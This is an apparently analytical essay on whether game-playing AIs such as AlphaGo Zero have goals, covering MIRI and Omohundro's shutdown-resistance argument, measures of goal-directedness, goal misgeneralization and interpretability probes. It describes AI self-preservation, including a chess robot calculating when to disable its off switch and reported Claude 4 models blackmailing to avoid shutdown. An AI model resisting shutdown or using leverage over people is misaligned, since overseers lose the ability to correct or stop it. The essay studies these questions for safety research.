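Diagnostic dilution is the critic's name for the error of replacing what we know about a system with a vaguer description that follows from it, then estimating the probability of an outcome from that description alone. Suppose you have to guess how many children a stranger has. The answer is a non-negative integer that fits into 32 bits of computer memory, and more than 99.9% of such integers are above a million. It would be silly to conclude that the stranger probably has over a million children, because we also know that the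 number is a count of someone's children.

The critic then imagines an AI that builds football stadiums by itself. It would show many goal-directed behaviours, such as working around unreliable suppliers or declining to spend the budget on a magnificent statue. As the critic reconstructs MIRI's reasoning, goal-directed systems often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, so the stadium builder probably would too. The critic objects that we imagined how the AI builds stadiums to work out that it must deal with suppliers, and if we imagine the same thing again, we find no need for it to eliminate anyone.

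The two probabilities can be far apart. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible goal-directed systems, 900 would eliminate a threat, but none of the 50 stadium builders in the set would. The probability that a system would eliminate a threat is then 90% given *Y* (it is goal-directed) and zero given *X* (it is a stadium builder).

The chess program Stockfish is a real example. If Stockfish is goal-oriented, and goal-oriented systems tend to resist being shut down, it seems to follow that Stockfish probably resists shutdown. MIRI's employee avoids this conclusion by considering what Stockfish can do. The critic is in effect asking for the same care with more capable systems.

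One commenter replied that the vaguer description is misleading only when *X* is an unusual case of *Y*. Since every system that fits *X* also fits *Y*, the probabilities must satisfy

$$P(X \mid Y) \le \frac{P(\text{not } A \mid Y)}{P(\text{not } A \mid X)}$$

With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is 0.1/1, so stadium builders can make up at most 10% of goal-directed systems, and they make up 5%. The commenter considers systems that do long projects the standard example of goal-directed systems. If so, using the broader class loses little. The critic answered that the limit is easy to satisfy because any particular project is a tiny part of what imaginable agents might do. The inequality is correct, but it can't settle the matter without a principled way to count possible agents.

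Other replies dispute the stadium example. An AI building a stadium needs some way to deal with threats such as squatters, dishonest contractors and hostile regulators, and it may be hard to specify which threats it should handle. People also already know how to build stadiums and check the result. For harder tasks, such as eliminating all diseases, developers may not be able to test each part of the system separately or train it in an accurate simulation. The critic thinks curing diseases would still consist of recognisable science, negotiation and project management.

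Another commenter pointed out that building a stadium eventually ends, whereas an AI with the goal of running a stadium to maximise its income could always gain from more power. The critic objected that this assumes a goal, when the question was whether completing a task implies having one.

The critic concedes that MIRI's argument could be repaired in two ways. People may use AI in conflicts where it has to fight off attackers, or capable systems that are goal-directed in some ways may develop the other traits people associate with agents. MIRI would need to defend the second claim openly. The critic found weak evidence for it in experiments by the AI company Anthropic, in which Claude 4 models often resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down after being told to put their goal above all else.

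### The chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro gave the best-known argument that even a chess player would resist being switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) considers a chess-playing robot and predicts that, without special precautions, it will protect itself, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without caring who gets hurt. Broersen, on Responsible Intelligent Systems, replied that these tactics lie outside a chess program's search space. The argument about the off switch needs five premises:

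1. The robot values winning as many games as possible.
2. It can predict that it will win no more games once someone switches it off.
3. It has an action that makes this less likely.
4. It chooses whichever action leads to the most wins on average.
5. It values nothing else that would count against that action.

Omohundro (2013) states the opening premise explicitly in a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives*. He also notes that nothing in the robot's simple utility function gives murder a negative weight.

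Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games if it stays on. There is a 50% chance that somebody will switch it off before it plays any of them. It can prevent this, but the time and effort would cost it 5 wins. Its two options are worth

$$\text{Do nothing: } 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50 \qquad \text{Prevent it: } 100 - 5 = 95$$

The robot therefore prevents the switch-off, even though it doesn't fear death. A robot that expects *N* wins, faces a probability *p* of being switched off and must give up *k* wins to prevent it will act whenever *k* is less than *pN*. If it must give up 5 wins, it acts when the risk is above 5% if it expects 100 wins, and above 0.05% if it expects 10,000. A robot that expects more wins therefore tolerates less risk.

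Omohundro proposes giving such systems values that count against harmful actions. If the robot's values counted resisting its operators as a loss of 60 wins, prevention would be worth 35 wins, and the robot would leave the switch alone. But if 10,000 wins were at stake, doing nothing would be worth 5,000 and prevention 9,995 before the penalty, so a penalty of 60 would be too small to stop it.

AlphaZero satisfies two of the premises well enough. Its search looks for moves with a high expected result, and nothing else it values gets in the way. It fails the other three:

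| What the argument needs | What AlphaZero has |
|---|---|
| A value that increases with the number of games won | A result of +1, 0 or −1 for the current game |
| A model that includes the off switch | The rules of chess, which predict only positions |
| An action that affects the switch | 4,672 possible moves, all on the board |

AlphaZero's return covers only the current game, so it would gain nothing by protecting its next 100 games. That alone doesn't remove the incentive to avoid being switched off in the middle of a game. Suppose its position is worth 0.8, there is a 10% chance of a switch-off before the game ends, and a switch-off counts as a loss. The true value is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62, and a program that included this risk in its calculations could raise its expected return by preventing the switch-off. AlphaZero's search still gives 0.8, because none of the positions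 it can examine includes an off switch.

Engineers could change these features one at a time. If they rewarded AlphaZero for its total wins over 100 games, its search would still have only chess moves to choose from. If they gave it an extra output that disabled the off switch, its search couldn't predict what that output would do. But if AlphaZero were sometimes switched off during training and this counted as a loss, the network might learn by trial and error to use the output anyway. The lack of any action that affects the switch is therefore the strongest of the three protections, which supports the MIRI employee's explanation of why chess programs are safe.

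In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro gives a shorter version of the argument, which is that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it plays none when turned off. But "play good chess" can mean playing well in whatever games there are, or playing as much good chess as possible. Only a system with the second aim has a reason to make sure there are more games. AlphaZero's training rewards something closer to the first aim.

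A broader objection is that Omohundro assumes a particular kind of machine. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the frightening scenarios come from imagining AI as a logical reasoner with explicit goal statements and a utility to maximise. He proposes systems in which many small elements adjust to one another under weak constraints, so that motivation depends on context and no single number determines it. He points out that about seven billion people already work this way, whereas nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

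Omohundro claimed in his 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a system's design doesn't matter. He argued that a system able to improve itself would remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive round in circles for ever. A system without such inconsistencies, he said, acts as if it were maximising a utility function. AlphaZero can't test this prediction, since it never redesigns itself, but it does show that maximising an explicit number isn't enough to make a system resist being switched off.

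### Where the two views part

Given the limits its designers set, neither Broersen nor MIRI expects AlphaGo Zero to protect its power supply or seek territory away from the board. They disagree about whether to describe it as pursuing winning within those limits. No result at Go could settle this, because they expect the same behaviour from a Go program.

MIRI would also agree with Broersen that some broader systems, such as a chess-playing drone that can kill, would be dangerous. But Broersen attributes the danger to what the designers put into the search space, while MIRI expects danger to come with the ability to complete long projects in the world, whether or not anyone intended it.

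Explanations of why chess engines are safe have different implications for a language model trained to play chess, which has narrow training but a wide range of outputs. If narrow training makes the engines safe, as *Chess bots do not have goals* argues, chess training should leave the model with no desire to win. If their small action space makes them safe, the model lacks that protection, though this doesn't show that it has a harmful aim.

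A system that completed year-long projects and still stopped whenever its operators told it to would be evidence against MIRI's argument. MIRI could answer that the system wasn't yet capable enough, since MIRI's prediction is about AI that is smarter than people.

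## What would show that a game player has a goal

Whether AlphaGo Zero has the goal of winning depends on what counts as a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, some based only on what a system does and others on how it chooses what to do.

### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett used a chess computer to explain the intentional stance. Somebody could try to predict its next move by tracing the current through its circuits (the physical stance) or by studying how its program works (the design stance), but with a good program, both take far too long. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. For Dennett, the success of such predictions justifies saying that the computer wants to win.

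The intentional stance is less useful for simpler things. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone that follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path without referring to a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it's too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The paper says there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, even without the tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a few words long.

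When a program is far stronger than any human player, we can often use the stance to predict only that it will win, not which moves it will make. We can still use it to distinguish some goals from others. In the earlier choice between moves A and B, a program that wants to win should play A, and one that wants territory should play B. But we can't use the stance to determine whether the program also wants to stay switched on, because we would predict the same moves either way.

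Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. Those goals are easy to identify for a chess computer, because people built it to play chess, but much harder for a neural network with a trillion parameters. The objection therefore matters less for a Go program than for a general model.

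### Ngo's six traits

Ngo distinguishes what designers select a system to do well from the goals the system itself has. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, though no insect understands the society. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thinks it probably also describes AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which can win the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 without understanding what winning is or how their actions help.

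To have goals of its own in the sense that worries Ngo, a system needs six traits, each of which comes in degrees. He doesn't rate AlphaZero, but its published design makes it possible to do so:

| Trait | What it requires | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None, since its inputs describe only the game |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | High, but only for sequences of legal moves |
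| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | High, since the search favours moves with better expected results |
| Scale | Responding to effects that are distant in space and time | Low, since nothing after the current game counts |
| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the plan it judges best | High, since one search chooses every move |
| Flexibility | Changing its plans when circumstances change | High for any reply on the board, but new rules would call for new training |

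Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. He considers a satellite navigation system slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. AlphaZero is much more consequentialist than that. It also plans more explicitly than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, whose networks choose actions without a tree search. AlphaZero is weakest in self-awareness and scale, the traits Omohundro's chess robot needs to protect itself.

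Ngo argues that these traits don't come automatically with intelligence and that training has to select for them. He expects competition between agents to select for them strongly, because opponents exploit plans that can't adapt. He also suggests that agents trained against each other in a small domain might learn a goal of outcompeting others and keep it when they operate on a much larger scale.

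Ngo thinks an agent's goals consist of concepts it already has, and that they extend to new situations only as far as those concepts do. AlphaZero's self-play is competitive training in a small domain, and its network receives nothing from which it could form a concept of a rival outside the game. If Ngo is right, this training would not give AlphaZero goals about such rivals.

### Agents and devices

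Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. If it is a device, a rule connects what it observes directly to what it does. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. They give the two explanations equal probability at the start, then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

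One experiment compared two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation assumes that the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. The device explanation assumes that its next step depends only on its last step and what is in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was far better. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon still counted as one, although 36 would have been enough.

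For a Go program, the result depends on how the method penalises complicated explanations. A device can be any program, including a short one that searches for the best Go move and plays it. This device imitates an agent perfectly, and its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the search code. If the penalty depends only on length, the method barely distinguishes the device from the agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss penalising long running times as well, but warn that this can make everything look like an agent unless the method also penalises complicated goals more heavily.

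With a suitable penalty for longer descriptions, a strong Go program counts as an agent. So does an endgame tablebase, because "it plays the best move" is a much shorter description than the table itself.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising a particular utility function predicts the system's choices.

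To calculate it, one first chooses a utility function *U*. A system that pursues *U* may do so well or badly, so for every achievable level of success one finds the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. One then takes whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtracts how well random guessing predicts them:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\ln \pi^*(D \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

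Here π is the system's actual policy, π* stands for the policies built from *U*, *D* ranges over the decisions, *s* is the information available to the system at each decision, and *n*<sub>D</sub> is the number of options at *D*.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes to the side with cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor gives this a probability of 80%, so its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because avoiding an outcome counts as much as seeking it.

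One can apply the same formula to an invented Go endgame with ten legal moves, in which the program always plays a winning move:

| Winning moves among the ten | MEG for winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| 5 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| 10 | 0 |

Choosing a winning move is strong evidence that a program is trying to win if no other move wins, but no evidence if every move does. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small grid, where an optimal policy's goal-directedness score fell as they enlarged the area that counted as the goal.

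The measure can also distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of gaining territory. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two moves and always plays the one that is better for winning. Half the time, that move's expected margin is 13.6 points lower than the alternative's, and half the time it is 13.6 points higher. The hypothesis that the program optimises winning predicts every choice, so it scores 0.69. The hypothesis that it optimises territory is right half the time and wrong by the same margin the other half, so it predicts no better than guessing and scores 0.

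MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's goal-directedness score is always 0 for an outcome it can't affect. If no Go move changes whether the computer will be running tomorrow, a Go program has zero goal-directedness towards keeping it running. They also prove that goal-directedness can't increase further down a chain of causes. If the program's moves can influence a newspaper headline only through the result of the game, the program must be at least as goal-directed towards the result as towards the headline.

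Nobody can calculate MEG exactly for full Go, because there are far too many positions to work through. The experiments used a grid of 40 squares. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. If the system's own actions count as outcomes, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, since one can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions.

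### Where a goal would be in AlphaGo

None of these behavioural tests identifies a mechanism. If AlphaGo has a goal, the goal could be in the search, the value network, the policy network or some combination.

Readers of DeepMind's 2016 paper have debated whether AlphaGo is a consequentialist, meaning here a system that chooses actions by their predicted results. Its search and value network seem to make it one. But AlphaGo played better with its policy network, which had learned to predict experts' moves and didn't explicitly consider results. It may seem odd that imitation helped if choosing by results works so well.

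AlphaGo most likely uses the policy network because it saves time. On an almost empty board, evaluating every move with the value network would take around 360 calculations, whereas the policy network can produce a shortlist in one. A good search should also check some moves that don't look likely to win, because certain kinds of move usually fail but are occasionally brilliant. AlphaGo Zero's policy network learns directly which moves are worth examining, since it is trained to predict how often the search visited each move. If this explanation is right, imitation helps AlphaGo choose moves by their results.

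The search is the only part of AlphaGo Zero that explicitly compares outcomes and acts on the comparison. Whether the network also looks ahead internally is a separate question. Like Stockfish's search, it would favour losing moves if the signs of the scores were reversed. The value network's estimates direct it towards winning, together with the exact scoring rule for lines that reach the end of the game. The value network can't choose a move by itself, and although the policy network can, it doesn't need an explicit estimate of where the move leads. The best candidate for a goal is therefore the search and the values together, and DeepMind's engineers wrote the search by hand.

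Silver and colleagues measured how well AlphaGo Zero plays without search. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, the gap means that the network would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Yet the network's rating is close to that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which was 3,144.

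If having a goal requires explicitly comparing outcomes, AlphaGo Zero loses its goal when engineers remove the search. If having a goal means bringing about wins from many positions, the network alone still has one but achieves it less reliably. We can't tell from the ratings which definition is better, but they do show that a program can play strong Go without a tree search, so strong play isn't enough to establish that a program works by comparing outcomes.

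### An agent that ran past the coin

The candidate goals so far have all been close to what the designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a trained agent can keep its skill while pursuing something else.

One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

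The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training had not favoured getting the coin over going right, because both had earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin.

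In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it wanted the coin. The agent probably did slightly better because it was better at surviving. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

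The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. These resemble AlphaGo Zero's policy and value outputs. Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts had learned different things. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an actor seeking those positions would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the agent's goal is without saying which part one means.

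Another of their experiments is closer to the question about territory. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were only a means to the reward.

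A Go program could in principle pursue territory at the expense of winning, much as the agent in the keys-and-chests game pursued keys at the expense of opening chests. But AlphaGo Zero's training includes many positions in which grabbing territory loses the game. Its search also applies the exact scoring rule whenever it reaches the end of a game, whereas the CoinRun agent had no information showing that only the coin counted.

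### What later experiments found

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that an agent trained with the coin placed at various points in the last 20% of each level learned to find it anywhere.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved when ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops once the agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible may therefore never correct the mistake. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it doesn't conflict with the improvement Langosco and colleagues got by changing 2% of levels.

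As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignored the coin would keep getting levels where doing so greatly lowered its score. In their grid-world experiments, this training prevented the mistake more often than ordinary training did, but not always. A Go program's opponent in self-play does something similar for goals on the board, because it can exploit any position in which the program chooses territory over winning.

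Armstrong and colleagues raised the CoinRun agent's success rate to 71.70% without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm identified two possible goals, a person chose the right one, and the agent then trained on it. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

Agents that misgeneralise may have stable goals, or they may just behave oddly in unfamiliar places. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They trained some of the agents on one object and then on another. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

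If an agent has consistent preferences, we should be able to give each object a score and predict that the agent will usually choose the higher-scoring one. Brown and Young fitted the scores on some pairs of objects and tested them on the rest. In 89.73% of the new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, while guessing would be right about half the time. Nothing in the training had required this consistency. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so knowing an agent's latest reward isn't enough to predict what it will pursue.

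It is hard to predict which feature of a rewarded object an agent will pursue. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement like MEG shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher chose for it.

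One argument is that a goal can always be described more specifically. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Its behaviour in one maze fits all three, so a researcher has to decide which to test.

They also argue that the models are too simple when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a problem for Go, where every plan depends on the opponent's replies.

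Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifier may have been the wrong tool, so this is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside networks. Researchers could also study what a network computes as it runs, which may be easier to interpret than its weights.

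Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a mouse wandering at random in a maze without cheese would count as fully goal-directed, because no mouse could pursue cheese any better there. This objection doesn't work against MEG, which gives such a mouse a score of 0. They acknowledge the score in a footnote, but reply that every other behaviour in the maze would also score 0.

The best reply to their main argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. A car's speed is different relative to the road and relative to another car, but once we choose one of these, there is a correct answer. We can therefore accept part of the argument. MacDermott and colleagues had already warned that their score depends on the chosen outcomes and measures only the evidence those outcomes provide.

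We can often test more specific descriptions of a goal against each other by changing the situation. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" fitted the CoinRun agent equally well until researchers moved the coin. "It wants to win" and "it wants to win by at least ten points" predict different moves when a Go program can make a small win safer by giving up a large one. If two descriptions predict the same moves in every situation the program could encounter, as with the different values of *c* earlier, the choice between them is up to the observer.

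Rajcic and Søgaard take a much milder position than their title suggests. They are open to treating these measures as useful tools, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear and don't apply the measures too widely.

### The tests a Go program passes

For AlphaGo Zero, the results are as follows:

| Test | Result | Outcomes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Passes | Winning the current game |
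| Ngo's six traits | High on four, low on scale, no self-awareness | Results of legal moves in the current game |
| Agent or device | Agent, with a suitable penalty for complexity | Winning the current game |
| MEG | Above zero whenever its choices reliably favour winning | Results that its moves can change |
| Explicit comparison of outcomes | Passes with the search, unproven for the network alone | Positions that legal moves can reach |

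A Go program can therefore have a goal in a fairly demanding sense, as long as the goal concerns results on the board. AlphaGo Zero's goal is to win, and territory is only a means to that. KataGo's search also assigns some value to the score margin, so its goal includes territory to some extent. None of the tests gives reason to think that either program has a goal about its power supply, its opponent's computer or actual land.

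## What game-trained networks represent

Engineers write the rules that a Go program's search follows, but its network learns through training. The network might represent the game internally, including which groups are safe and which stones will be captured, or it might rely on a huge collection of shortcuts that happen to produce good moves. Both explanations often fit the moves, so researchers also study the numbers that a network computes while it plays.

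### Reading a network and changing it

When a network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the parameters, activations are different for each position. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each.

To look for a concept in a layer, researchers can train a probe, which is a small function that tries to calculate the concept from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

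$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

Here **z** is the list of activations, and training adjusts only the probe's own numbers **w** and *b*. The researchers then test the probe on new positions. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player is in check, they count correct answers. For a quantity *c* with an average of *c̄*, they calculate

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

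A perfect probe has an *r*² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an *r*² of 0. If the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average each time would give 8, so *r*² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

A network can make information about the board easier to extract from its input, much as unscrambling the pixels of an image makes the picture easier to see, but it can't add any. Researchers therefore also train probes on the raw input and on a network with random parameters. If those probes do as well as the ones trained on the game-playing network, the concept was already easy to extract and training contributed little.

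A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To find out, researchers change some activations partway through the calculation and observe the effect on the output. In one method, activation patching, they take two nearly identical positions and copy selected activations from the second into the network's calculation for the first. If the network then selects a different move, the original activations contained information it used to choose its first move.

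### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, so any human concepts in its network must have come from self-play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for them. They labelled positions from 100,000 human games with 116 concepts they had programmed themselves, along with the components of Stockfish's evaluation. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to ones that required more calculation, such as how freely a side's pieces can move.

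Many of the concepts were present in AlphaZero. In the longer 2021 version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues report that after 64,000 training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many concepts started to become readable around 32,000 steps into a million-step run, and a second run produced similar results. Early in training, AlphaZero's value estimates depended mostly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later.

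One concept was whether the opponent could deliver checkmate on the next move. Probes read this more accurately from later layers, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of possible moves before the tree search begins. In the 12 positions where the probe's estimate of White's chances most exceeded Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. This also suggests that the network had already accounted for the capture, whereas Stockfish accounts for such captures during its search.

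Probes did badly on some human concepts, including several about pawns. Stockfish's score for threats became easier for probes to predict during training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have stopped weighing threats the way Stockfish does, or it may have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

McGrath and colleagues warned that a probe might detect something that merely accompanies a concept. Changing the position doesn't easily solve this, because chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen also puts the king in check. They were also unsure whether changing activations directly would put the network in a state too unusual for the result to be meaningful.

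### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players might not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected, and looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations for which

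$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*, where **z**⁺ comes from the preferred line and **z**⁻ from a rejected one. Such a direction might correspond to something that the preferred plan increases, like the activity of a player's pieces. For plans that avoid something, the inequality goes the other way.

To find the useful directions, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them better than human games did.

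They tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
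| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating. The pawn's new position weakened the black king, which let White give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead.

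Four people is a small sample, and there was no untaught group for comparison. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may simply have encouraged the participants to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

The 2023 version of their paper also describes an intervention. They pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the direction for a known strategic theme and gave it puzzles on that theme. Its policy network solved more of the puzzles, and the improvement was largest for the directions that had identified their theme most accurately. At least some of these directions therefore affect the network's moves.

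Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero's plans include subgoals that help it win, such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board. Their results fit that assumption. If a Go program represents territory as something to pursue, it probably does so in a similar way, as a feature of positions that often leads to a win.

### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaGo Zero's network plays good Go even without its tree search, which raised the question of whether a network can look ahead by itself. Researchers have studied this most closely in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network with search switched off. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look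 for future moves in the activations for the squares where pieces would land.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network could solve but a smaller version couldn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because it lets the rook give checkmate on White's next turn.

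Jenner and colleagues patched the activations of one square at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives it. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the *third* move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the destinations of the first and third moves and the square they had altered, the largest effect from patching any of the other 61 squares was a drop of only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

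They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in this component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

The patching results are stronger evidence than the probe alone, because they show that the network's choice depends on information about a later move. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, as a tree search does.

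*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes could still detect the seventh move, but only weakly. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. The effects varied a lot with features of the position, such as whether checkmate was near and whether successive moves landed on the same square.

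The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move appears partway through the network's calculation but the network ends up choosing another. It concludes that look-ahead can still operate in these cases while learned preferences about moves override it.

These findings weaken the idea that only the hand-written search compares outcomes. They don't establish whether AlphaGo Zero's network compares outcomes, because it has a different design from Leela's and plays a different game.

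### Plans and boards that networks learned for themselves

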